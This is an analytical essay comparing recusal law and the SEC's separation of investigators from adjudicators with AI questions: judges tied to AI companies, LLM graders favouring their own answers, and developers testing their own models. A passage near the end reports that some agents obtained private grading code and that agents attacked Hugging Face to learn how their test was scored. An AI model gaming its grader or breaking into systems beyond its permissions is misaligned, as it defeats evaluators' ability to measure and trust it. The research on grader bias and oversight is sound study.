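AI developers could end up in the same position. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. *Anthropic AI Deal May Pay Justices, Trump* (Levy, 2025) reports that four justices (Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan and Gorsuch) wrote books in the pirated collection. They could claim up to $3,100 a book. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion AI Deal Covers Trump, Four Justices* notes that the legality of training AI on copyrighted books is likely to reach the Supreme Court. If all four withdrew from that case, five justices would remain,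 one fewer than the Court needs to hear it.

A justice owed money under an old settlement might not have to recuse themselves from a new case against a different company. The payment is not a stake in the new case, and the justice could decline it. But a justice whose books another developer had also copied might have a claim of their own, and its value would depend on the ruling.

### Is impartiality only one value among several?

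Vermeule argues that lawyers give the *nemo iudex* rule far too much reverence. Impartiality is one aim among several in designing an institution, and these aims can conflict. Sometimes nobody impartial is available. If federal courts could not rule on the limits of their own power, the decision would fall to state courts or Congress, which have interests of their own. In other cases an impartial judge costs too much, which is why small tennis tournaments let players call their own lines in the early rounds.

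An outsider may also know too little, or may use the job to gain control. Letting the president alone set legislators' pay, for example, would stop legislators from judging their own salaries but make them dependent on the president. People with a stake also sometimes take useful action that a neutral official would not bother with. Vermeule concludes that rule-makers should stop adding protections when the next one would do more harm than good.

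Vermeule uses cases about judges' own pay to answer the suggestion that the rule could be absolute for judges with a direct stake and flexible for everyone else. In those cases the stake is as direct as it could be, and the courts still allow the judges to sit.

Section 455 partly supports him. The exception for mutual funds and the permission to sell shares midway through a case are compromises between impartiality and the burden of recusal. But Congress did not let a judge weigh one $50 share against the delay of finding a replacement, or let the parties agree to overlook the share. This strictness makes sense because the judge with the conflict would be the one doing the weighing. Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* makes a similar point about a president who shuts down an investigation because he believes he is innocent. He may be deluding himself, and even if he is right,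 he will struggle to convince anyone else.

Vermeule's method works well for its intended audience, people who write rules, and it supports different rules for different courts. A trial court can usually replace a judge with little disruption, so a strict rule is worth having there. The Supreme Court has no substitutes, so each withdrawal is more disruptive. *Will* is an extreme case because no federal judge could have replaced those with a conflict, so it is of little help in deciding whether an ordinary judge who owns shares in the defendant should stay on the case.

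### AI companies in court

The journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for copyright infringement, seeking up to $150,000 per work. In February 2026 Judge Trina Thompson withdrew, "finding myself disqualified". Daily Journal's *Judge recuses in authors' copyright suit against AI companies* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and that a court spokesperson had nothing to add. The scope of the order was slightly unclear because its heading named Google as the lead defendant, but Anthropic took it to cover the whole case, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson recuses herself from John Carreyrou v. Google*.

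Judges typically withdraw from cases without explanation, according to Woodcock (2025), a federal judge. In *Order of Recusal*, issued in a hospital association's case, Woodcock made an exception and cited the financial-interest ground. The usual practice protects judges' privacy, but it prevents anyone from counting how often judges withdraw because of ties to AI companies.

Suing many developers together makes it more likely that the judge will have a conflict of interest. If a judge had a one-in-ten chance of a disqualifying tie to each company, and the ties were independent, the chance of a tie to at least one of six defendants would be about 47 percent. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a judge later required the writers to sue the companies separately. The judge in each case then needs to be free of ties to only one defendant.

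In June 2025 a Florida federal judge withdrew from a suit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. According to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, the judge stepped aside after a lawyer disclosed that the two had discussed the case the year before, when the judge was still in private practice. Nothing suggests that anyone planned this. But a company that consults many law firms will have spoken to some future judges, and the other side will rarely know which ones.

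The rules on shares and relatives pass the fast test and the persuasive test for the same reason as the ban on speaking fees. The appearance ground is easier to abuse. An AI system could search everything a judge has written or said in public for signs of prejudice, then draft a plausible motion from the results. The judge would have to answer each motion and might find it easier to leave the case. Opponents could use the same tools just as quickly to find real conflicts that a judge had missed.

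Persuasion is also hard to detect because it creates no financial or family tie. If a defendant's chatbot has changed a judge's mind about how AI systems work, courts may be able to treat the new view as bias under *Liteky* because it came from outside the case. But somebody has to know where the view came from, and the judge may have forgotten.

The most common test for recusal is the hardest to pass. A judge could well use a model made by the defendant to draft the ruling on that defendant's liability. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* describes a federal magistrate judge who has experimented with ChatGPT and Claude and regards AI as a "thought partner". Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* reports that staff of two other federal judges used ChatGPT and Perplexity to draft error-filled orders. The makers of ChatGPT and Perplexity were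 later defendants in the writers' suit.

Section 455 does not clearly cover this. The judge is not a party, and paying for a subscription does not make the judge an owner. Losing access to the model would probably be too small an inconvenience to count as an interest that the result could substantially affect. If the judge had asked the model about disputed facts, the ground for recusal based on private knowledge might apply. NCSC's *AI & the courts*, guidance from a research body that serves state courts, suggests that AI output could count as an improper outside communication or influence.

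The appearance test is the best fit for a judge who uses an AI model made by one of the parties. Reasonable people could doubt the impartiality of a ruling drafted by the defendant's product, whether or not the model actually favours its maker. A judge who drives a Ford can hear a case against Ford because the car plays no part in writing the decision. The parties can waive a problem of appearance after full disclosure, so the judge could tell them which model was involved and ask whether they objected. Without disclosure, the developer may be the only party able to find out, from its customer records, and it could choose to raise the matter only if it expected to lose.

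If every judge used the defendant's model, recusal would achieve nothing, because any replacement would have the same tie. The rule of necessity would then let the original judge sit. But the necessity would be weaker than in *Will*, because judges can stop using a program for the length of a case but cannot give up their salaries. A court could require them not to use any model made by a party, much as section 455 sometimes lets judges sell shares and stay on a case.

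A judge loses little by setting aside a model when its developer is the only one on trial, but a case against six developers could rule out most of the leading assistants. The judge may not know which models to avoid, because legal research products often run on another company's AI. For example, CoCounsel, a legal assistant now owned by Thomson Reuters, launched in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4. A judge who stops using a model when a case begins will also still remember its answers from the month before.

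## AI systems that grade their own work

Many AI models rate their own answers too highly, though researchers disagree about how much and why. The rule against judging one's own cause does not obviously apply to a model that grades its own answers because, unlike the college that fined Thomas Bonham, the model earns nothing from its verdict.

### Why developers use models as graders

Human graders are slow and expensive. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 for two AI models to score 2,000 answers. They estimated that human raters would have taken 200 to 300 hours and cost $5,000 to $7,500, assuming three raters per answer and two to three minutes per rating. They also cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters 80 to 85 percent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

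A grading request is an ordinary prompt that contains the question, one or more answers, a scoring guide and instructions for reporting the verdict. Three formats are common.

| Format | What the grader receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | One answer and a scale | A number, such as 7 out of 10 |
| Pairwise comparison | Two answers to the same question | The better one |
| Rubric | One answer and a list of pass/fail criteria | Yes or no for each criterion |

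In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) give their graders an example of the rubric format. The criterion is that a sentence must be all in lower case, and the answer to be graded is "Here is a sentence". The grader should return "false" because of the capital H.

Developers use the scores to compare models and to train them to give answers that score well. Pombal and colleagues warn that training with a biased grader can create a loop in which a model learns to score higher without getting better at the task.

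### What "own cause" means for a model

Self-preference bias is the tendency of an AI model used as a grader to score its own output higher than it deserves, which can happen without any motive. Most research on it goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which uses "self" to mean only that the same model wrote and graded a text, without claiming that the model has any idea of itself.

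Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. Graders often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89 percent of the time when the order changed, and GPT-4 25 percent of the time. All three models favoured their own summaries when the researchers averaged the results from the two orders.

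In separate prompts, the models had to identify their own summaries. GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised both models' accuracy above 90 percent. The better a model became at recognising its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference but acknowledged that the correlation could not prove it.

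### Telling bias from merit

A model that usually picks its own answers over another model's may be biased, or its answers may be better. Comparing its choices with people's can help show which. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. When people had preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 also picked it 94.5 percent of the time. When they had preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 picked that answer only 42.5 percent of the time. The researchers count the 52-point difference as GPT-4's bias.

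This method needs human ratings, which are the expense that AI graders are supposed to avoid. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the people with a reference judgment, the combined verdict of three other AI models. They assume that a grader's preference for its own answer depends on the real difference in quality, δ, plus a bias, b. A function, σ, converts the total into a probability that the grader chooses its own answer. An unbiased reference depends on δ alone, so subtracting it leaves what the bias adds:

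self-preference = average of σ(δ + b) − average of σ(δ)

In practice each term is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the model's answer is preferred. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1-70B and chose its own 52.3 percent of the time. The reference judgment favoured Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers. Qwen would have looked slightly biased if compared only with Llama, which chose Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time on the same pairs.

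| Model, compared with Llama 3.1-70B | Win rate by its own grading | Reference win rate | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 points |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 points |

QwQ-32B chose its own answers 93 percent of the time but showed almost no measured bias, because the reference graders also preferred those answers 92.4 percent of the time. The method may understate bias in a model like this, since the model can't choose its own answers much more often than the graders already do.

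The result also depends on the reference being right. Chen and colleagues asked people to judge 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. People chose the larger model's answer 63 percent of the time and the reference graders did so 66 percent of the time, but the two groups agreed on only 74 pairs.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model may choose its own wrong answer over a correct one either because it favours itself or because it cannot tell which answer is right. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ran the comparison again. If the grader chooses the substitute just as often, it is grading that question badly rather than favouring itself.

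They repeated four earlier studies with this check, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. About 90 percent of the measured self-preference also appeared with the substitute answers. GPT-4's bias reversed in the news summaries, where it was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than an equally inferior one by another model.

The remaining tenth was concentrated in certain models and tasks. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the bias grew steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points in the smallest to 19.3 in the largest. Chen and colleagues had instead found small models far more biased than large ones. The likely reason is that small models grade badly in general, and subtracting a reference judgment counts some of their mistakes as favouritism.

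### Results from newer models

Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier. Studies of newer models still find substantial self-preference, though not in all of them.

Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, so nobody could dispute the right verdict. In one experiment, twelve models graded computer code against 5,685 pass/fail tests. The researchers counted how often each grader passed code that had failed a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code by unrelated models, though it made few errors overall, and 97 percent of its verdicts were correct. When the researchers grouped the code by how hard it was to grade, the ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, which suggests that harder-to-spot bugs in GPT-5's code don't fully explain the gap.

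The researchers also tested the graders on medical conversations, using criteria written by people. After they adjusted for GPT-5's general leniency, it still scored itself over 4 points higher out of 100 than a panel of models did. That difference could change how the leading models rank. The Llama models showed no clear bias of this kind.

Yang and colleagues tested 20 models as graders and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. They paired answers of nearly equal quality, showed each pair in both orders, and counted how often a grader chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the grader chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1 percent of the time, against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Anthropic's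 Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3 percent of the time, against a baseline of 42.2 percent.

In the coding experiment, however, the same Claude model was 1.78 times as likely to pass failing code when it had written the code itself as when unrelated models had written it. A model's bias on one task may therefore not reliably predict its bias on another.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Each model answered 620 medical questions that practising American doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. Because all eight ranked the same answer, its quality could not explain a difference.

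On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight models showed this bias, from 0.32 positions for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 percent of its competitors' answers, but the other models usually ranked it first too, so its bias was only 0.97 positions.

The researchers then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions, this time naming each answer's author. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced it.

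The study has an important gap because doctors have not finished checking the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol may sometimes be right when it disagrees with the other seven graders. A model may also write the kind of answer it would rate highly from anyone, just as a teacher's own essay would probably do well under that teacher's marking scheme. This would still be unfair to the other models if the grading model's preferences are not a good measure of quality.

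### Predictable text or recognised authorship?

If hiding names does not help, graders must be responding to something in the answers themselves, which Wataoka and colleagues think is predictability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is under those probabilities, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model.

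Most of the graders that Wataoka and colleagues tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and this preference was about as strong whether or not the graders had written the answers. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had found a similar pattern when comparing GPT-4's ratings of summaries with those of human experts. But Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexity figures from GPT-4, so their explanation is untested on the most biased model in their study.

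One experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in the same lively style, and Llama 3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. The rewriting would have made the model's own text both less predictable to it and harder for it to recognise. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely associated with a model's ability to recognise its own text than with perplexity.

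Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove style altogether by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then grade one another's selections. A simple program could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. But the graders showed no overall self-preference after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader, and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks.

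The researchers then added labels, some of them false. Labeling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made it. Predictability cannot explain the increase, because the selections had not changed.

Chae and colleagues also argue that if familiarity caused the bias, it should have appeared without labels, because a model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This argument is weaker because Wataoka's explanation is about wording, and no model had written any of the sentences, which all came from the same list.

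Their labels raised scores for a model's own work, whereas the names in the medical study slightly reduced the bias. One possible reason is that a grader may not know from a product name which answer is its own, while "your own selection" makes this explicit. Hiding authorship is therefore still worthwhile, even though it does not reduce a preference for the text itself. It is particularly useful when a system asks a model to improve a draft and tells it that the draft is its own.

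### Why a grader cannot declare its conflict

A human judge can look up a shareholding and disclose it, but an AI grader's preference for its own answers can be detected only by averaging over many grades. Ansari and colleagues needed hundreds of questions and seven other graders to measure this bias in GPT-5.6 Sol, and their results could not show whether Sol had ranked any particular answer too high.

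Asking the grader for its reasons is unlikely to reveal the bias. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked two models to choose between pairs of answers and explain their choices, after adding made-up labels for the answers' sources and dates. On one set of questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950, but only 42 percent when the researchers swapped the labels. None of the explanations mentioned the labels, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. The experiment did not test self-preference, but it suggests that a grader's explanation can leave out what changed its verdict.

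Recusal law can require a judge to step aside without proof of bias. A similar rule for AI would bar a model from grading its own output, even if no one had measured a bias. The rule would exclude some good graders, including models that are neutral about their own work. But excluding a model would be far less disruptive than a Supreme Court justice's recusal, because another model can take over within minutes.

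Pombal and colleagues found that graders can also favour other models in their own family. This bias is harder to deal with because nobody has a list of which models count as related, whereas Section 455 specifies which relatives' involvement in a case can disqualify a judge. Developers may also train one model on another's output, even across companies, and the researchers say it is an open question how to define and measure relatedness.

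A developer could instead keep the grader, measure its average bias, and correct its scores. Nobody can do this with a human judge. But the correction would have to match the task and the format. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other models did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A correction based on its rankings would have made its scores worse. Developers would also have to measure the bias again each time they replaced the model.

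Changing the instructions can reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This cut the bias by an average of 31.5 percent in the models where it had been large. Combining graders from different model families also helps, as long as they do not make the same errors.

### Speed, persuasion and the same model on both sides

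A ban on self-grading passes the fast test because it depends on who wrote an answer, which speed does not change. It only partly passes the persuasive test, because a grader with no tie to the author can still reward features that have little to do with quality. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of about 1.3 positions, though some of the extra text may have been useful.

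A system that learns how its grader works can aim directly for what the grader rewards. OpenAI reported that some of its agents obtained private grading code in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be seeking information about how their test was scored. Replacing the grader with an unrelated model would not have prevented either incident.

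The ban is weakest when the model is widely used, because whoever runs the grader may not know which model wrote the text. Employers now use AI models to screen résumés that applicants have written with AI. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before AI writing tools became widespread and had several models write their own versions. Most models strongly preferred their own versions to the human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. They favored their own versions over those of other models less consistently.

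In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who submitted human-written résumés. Telling the employer's model to ignore where a résumé came from, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own résumés over human-written ones by 17 to 63 percent. Switching to a different model would probably do less, because it might help a different group of applicants but would still leave people who write their own résumés at a disadvantage.

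## Separating investigators from adjudicators in agencies

Many American agencies decide cases they brought themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, writes rules, investigates suspected breaches and prosecutes them before judges it employs. Its commissioners authorise the charges and later hear the appeal. Zaring (2015), in *Enforcement Discretion at the SEC*, calls the agency plaintiff, judge and reviewer. Unlike the mayor in *Tumey*, the commissioners earn nothing from a guilty verdict, but they have already decided that the case was worth bringing. An AI developer that tests its own model and then decides whether to release it combines similar roles, and also has a financial stake in the decision.

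### How Congress built a wall inside agencies

In 1937 a committee advising President Roosevelt objected that in the independent commissions "the same men are obliged to serve both as prosecutors and as judges". It argued that even a fair ruling would look like an attempt to justify the charges. The committee wanted to split each commission into an administrative section and an independent judicial section. Congress passed a bill in 1940 that would have imposed strict procedures on agencies, but Roosevelt vetoed it because he was waiting for a report from a second committee, under the Attorney General.

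That committee reported in 1941. Its members all agreed that nobody should investigate or argue a case and then decide it, but they disagreed about the remedy. The minority wanted to move the decisions to separate tribunals or to the courts. The majority thought this unnecessary because the disqualifications were "personal psychological ones" that came from doing the work of an investigator or advocate. On this view, an agency only had to keep the people who had done that work on a case from deciding it. The Senate Judiciary Committee (1945) adopted the majority's view, and Congress enacted it in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

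Section 554(d) of Title 5, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, separates investigators from adjudicators. The official who hears the evidence must also write the first decision. That official may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and can take part, and may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. Staff who investigated or prosecuted a case may not advise on the decision in that case or a factually related one, except as witnesses or lawyers in public proceedings.

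These rules do not apply to the heads of the agency. An SEC commissioner can read the investigators' arguments for charging a company, vote to charge it, and vote two years later on whether it broke the law. Congress had given the commissioners both jobs, so separating those jobs would have required creating a new body, which the minority wanted.

In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court described the practice that Congress was trying to end with the Administrative Procedure Act. The inspector who presided over a deportation hearing could also question the immigrant, cross-examine the immigrant's witnesses and present the government's evidence. A different inspector normally investigated the case, but the two might swap roles the next day. The Court held that the Act applied to deportation hearings, but Congress exempted them later that year.

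### *Withrow v. Larkin* and its premises

In 1973 Wisconsin's medical licensing board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. It suspected him of practising under another name, splitting fees and letting an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic. His lawyer attended the closed hearings but could not cross-examine witnesses. The board then announced a second hearing on whether to suspend his licence, this time with full rights of defence. A federal court stopped the hearing, reasoning that the board could not fairly rule on charges it had investigated itself.

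In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously held that combining investigation and adjudication does not by itself violate the constitutional right to a fair hearing. Anyone who claims that it does must overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity" in adjudicators. The Court also relied on the second hearing, where Larkin, a doctor, could answer the evidence before the board made a final decision. It treated the decision to bring charges as provisional. Like a judge who signs an arrest warrant and then presides at the trial, a board that found grounds for a charge could later clear the doctor without admitting a mistake.

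The Court supported its presumption with precedents but offered no evidence about how people behave after they have accused somebody. Its conclusion is easier to accept on the facts of the case. Larkin did not deny that an employee had gathered the evidence and a state lawyer had presented it, so the board members had listened to the investigation without conducting it. After the lower court's ruling, the board took a simple further step and began assigning one member to investigate each new case and keeping the others out of the investigation.

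Under *Withrow*, adjudicators with a financial interest in the result must still step aside, and a court may find that the special facts of a case make the risk of unfairness too high. The Court also said that officials who review their own earlier decisions raise a different problem, which it did not have to settle. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), it ruled that a state chief justice should not have heard the appeal of a man whose death sentence he had authorised prosecutors to seek decades earlier. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that this decision casts doubt on letting agency commissioners approve charges and then rule on them, because their position is similar to the chief justice's.

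### How the SEC's wall leaked

The SEC's adjudication staff write confidential memoranda advising the commissioners how to rule. The agency disclosed in its *Commission Statement Relating to Certain Administrative Adjudications* (2022) that enforcement staff had been able to open some of them. Clerks in the enforcement division collected the division's own memoranda from a shared database, where nobody had restricted access to the adjudicators' memoranda. The clerks did not distinguish between the two kinds and emailed both to colleagues, who often uploaded them to files that every enforcement lawyer could read.

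In a second statement, the SEC (2023) identified 28 pending cases in which enforcement clerks had opened case-specific memoranda, and 61 more covered only by general procedural memoranda. The reviewers interviewed more than 250 people and analysed over 25 million rows of access logs. They found no evidence that any lawyer assigned to one of the 28 cases had opened a memorandum about it before the commissioners approved the memorandum's recommendation. In 23 of the cases, the enforcement division had filed nothing between the clerks' first access and the commissioners' vote. Its filings in the other five were about unrelated matters.

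The SEC still dismissed 42 pending cases (Insurance Journal, *SEC to Dismiss 42 Enforcement Cases After Internal Data Mishap*, 2023). It also agreed to lift industry bans in about 50 cases, Schroeder reported for Reuters.

SEC employees carried out the review under the agency's General Counsel, whose office includes the adjudication staff and hired the outside firm that helped. The agency was investigating its own lapse. The access logs make its findings more credible than interviews alone would, though logs don't record conversations. The review also found less obvious leaks. After the commissioners had voted, clerks had emailed several adjudication memoranda to a supervisor of enforcement lawyers in New York to ask where to file them. Thirteen weekly reports to senior enforcement officials had included brief details of the adjudication staff's recommendations. One was from February 2016,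 six years before the public heard about the problem.

Section 554(d) bars prosecutors from advising on a decision, but reading a memorandum from the commissioners' advisers does not count as advising. A prosecutor who learned the advisers' concerns from it could fix the weak points in the case before the ruling, and the defendant would never find out why the argument had changed.

### Did the SEC win more often before its own judges?

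Even complete separation from investigators might not make in-house judges impartial. In May 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC had won 90 percent of contested cases before its own judges since October 2010, compared with 69 percent in federal court. According to Compliance Week, the newspaper also found that one judge had held all 28 defendants in his contested cases liable on at least some charges. A former SEC judge, Lillian McEwen, alleged that the chief judge had questioned her loyalty to the agency because of her rulings. The SEC's inspector general investigated and found no evidence to support claims of bias.

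Zaring read 359 initial decisions that SEC judges issued between July 2010 and March 2015. About half were defaults, in which the defendant did not respond. The SEC got everything it asked for in 98.9 percent of uncontested cases, 81.8 percent of those in which defendants represented themselves, and 70.6 percent of those in which they had lawyers. Partial SEC victories count as failures in the last figure, so it is consistent with the newspaper's 90 percent. It also shows that defendants with lawyers often got the penalty reduced.

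Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, collected the SEC's enforcement actions against 10,967 defendants from fiscal years 2007 to 2015. Federal judges ruled for the agency in 88 percent of cases, and its in-house judges did so in 90 percent. The newspaper found a much larger gap because it left out summary judgments, in which a judge decides without a trial, and most SEC cases that reach a judge end that way. The SEC also tends to take insider trading and accounting fraud cases to federal court, and those are harder to win in either forum.

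These corrections invalidate the newspaper's comparison, but they do not prove that the in-house judges were neutral. The SEC chose where to file each case, and most defendants settled. If the SEC sent its weaker cases to its own judges, an equal win rate would mean that those judges were easier to convince. Velikonja accepts that the available data cannot settle the question. McEwen's allegation also concerns pressure from another judge, which separating judges from prosecutors would not prevent.

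### What *Axon* and *Jarkesy* changed

Before 2023, a company that thought an agency's structure was unconstitutional usually had to go through the agency's whole procedure before it could raise the point in federal court. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, objected to this when the FTC challenged one of its acquisitions. Michelle Cochran, an accountant, had a similar dispute with the SEC. The Supreme Court decided the two cases together in *Axon v. FTC* (2023) and held that both could take their constitutional claims straight to a federal trial court. The Court did not rule on the claims themselves, which in Axon's case included an objection to one agency acting as both prosecutor and judge.

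In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a defendant has a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks a financial penalty for securities fraud. The SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 through its own process. The majority reasoned that a case seeking a fine to punish fraud resembles the lawsuits that juries heard when the Bill of Rights was adopted. Enforcement clerks had also opened nine adjudication memoranda about Jarkesy's case, but the Court did not base its ruling on that.

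*Jarkesy* gives these defendants something close to the complete separation the 1941 minority wanted. The SEC can still investigate and sue, but a court decides. The ruling does not abolish in-house adjudication, and *Beyond Jarkesy* (2025) proposes a way for the SEC to keep using its own judges. An AI developer accused of deceiving its investors could insist on a jury if the SEC sought a fine. If the FTC sought only an order to stop a deceptive practice, its commissioners could probably decide the case themselves.

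Agency heads are exempt from this separation, so FTC commissioners take part in both the charge and the verdict. The exemption matters more now that *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) lets the president dismiss commissioners at will, because a developer with influence over the president has two chances to benefit from that influence.

### Developers that test their own models

Section 554(d) binds government agencies, not companies, so a developer can build a model, choose and run the tests, and decide whether the results justify a release. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decides, with oversight from a committee of the board. This resembles an agency that separates its investigating staff from its adjudicating staff but exempts its heads from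 that separation.

*Withrow* is a poor defence of this arrangement. The Court's presumption of honesty does not extend to adjudicators with a financial interest, and a developer earns money by releasing its model. Larkin could attend a hearing and answer the evidence, but the people a dangerous model might harm usually have no hearing before its release. A developer is also more likely to be too easy on itself, whereas an agency that brings charges may be too hard on an outsider.

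Outside evaluators can reduce the conflict, depending on how much the developer still controls.

| Evaluator | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who controls access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | The developer's managers | The developer | The developer, which usually gives this team the most |
| Paid outside evaluator | The developer, by contract | The developer | The developer, on the contract's terms |
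| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, unless a law compels access |

Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR took no money from OpenAI for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR explained that this was because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between access to more information and freedom to publish its findings. Readers cannot check whether the approval requirement changed anything of substance in METR's report.

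Government institutes do not depend on developers for money. But to test models before release, Britain's AI Security Institute has relied largely on voluntary agreements, which developers can decline to renew. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and fine providers that refuse. Public evaluators also face pressure, since a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a bad result.

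If Congress required a federal licence to release a powerful model, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 might not keep investigators out of the licensing decision. Section 554(d), which separates the two roles, exempts initial licences, and none of section 554 applies to proceedings in which decisions "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections". The exception for tests makes sense when anyone who repeated the test would get the same result, as with weighing a truck. But AI evaluators have to choose which abilities to look for and how hard to look, so two honest teams can reach different results. Congress would need to write a separation rule into the licensing law itself.

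A developer could copy parts of section 554(d) voluntarily. Its testers could report to the board instead of the executive in charge of products, and the people who trained the model could submit their arguments in writing for outsiders to read. Neither step would remove the company's interest in the result. Paying evaluators from a central pool would do more to insulate them, especially if they were assigned at random, as researchers once did with pollution auditors in India.

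### The same AI tool on both sides of the wall

The rule separating investigators from adjudicators still works when AI systems act quickly, because speed does not change who may advise whom, but the physical barrier between their files is weaker. The SEC's clerks passed memoranda around by email over several years, whereas an AI agent told to keep the case files complete could, in one night, copy every memorandum it had permission to read. Speed could also help the agency by letting software check access logs every day instead of after a scandal.

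Separating investigators from adjudicators gives partial protection against persuasive AI systems. Investigators must make their case in the open, where the other side can reply, which helps however persuasive they are. But agency heads may hear the staff's arguments in private before approving charges, and an AI system could make those arguments more convincing. The separation also doesn't protect against a developer that persuades both the investigators and the adjudicators.

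An agency's AI assistant can undermine the separation of investigators from adjudicators. The Attorney General's Committee on Administrative Procedure assumed in 1941 that bias came from a person's own work on a case, so separating the people would keep their thinking separate. Suppose an enforcement lawyer and an adjudicator never speak to each other but both use the same assistant. If it keeps a shared memory or can search both sets of files, it may give the adjudicator the lawyer's theory of the case as ordinary background, without either of them knowing. The Administrative Procedure Act bars an investigating "employee or agent" from advising on the decision, but Congress wrote that phrase in 1946 with people in mind, and it is doubtful that it covers software.

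Separate accounts, separate memories and strict file permissions would largely fix that. They would not help if the assistant gave both users the same mistaken view of a technical question, which it could do without passing any information between them. A committee studying immigration inspectors in 1940 warned of a similar problem among human staff. It said the way the service organised them "tends toward an identity of viewpoint", even among inspectors who mostly did only one of the two jobs. An agency could reduce this risk by giving its investigators and adjudicators models from different families, none made by a party to the case.

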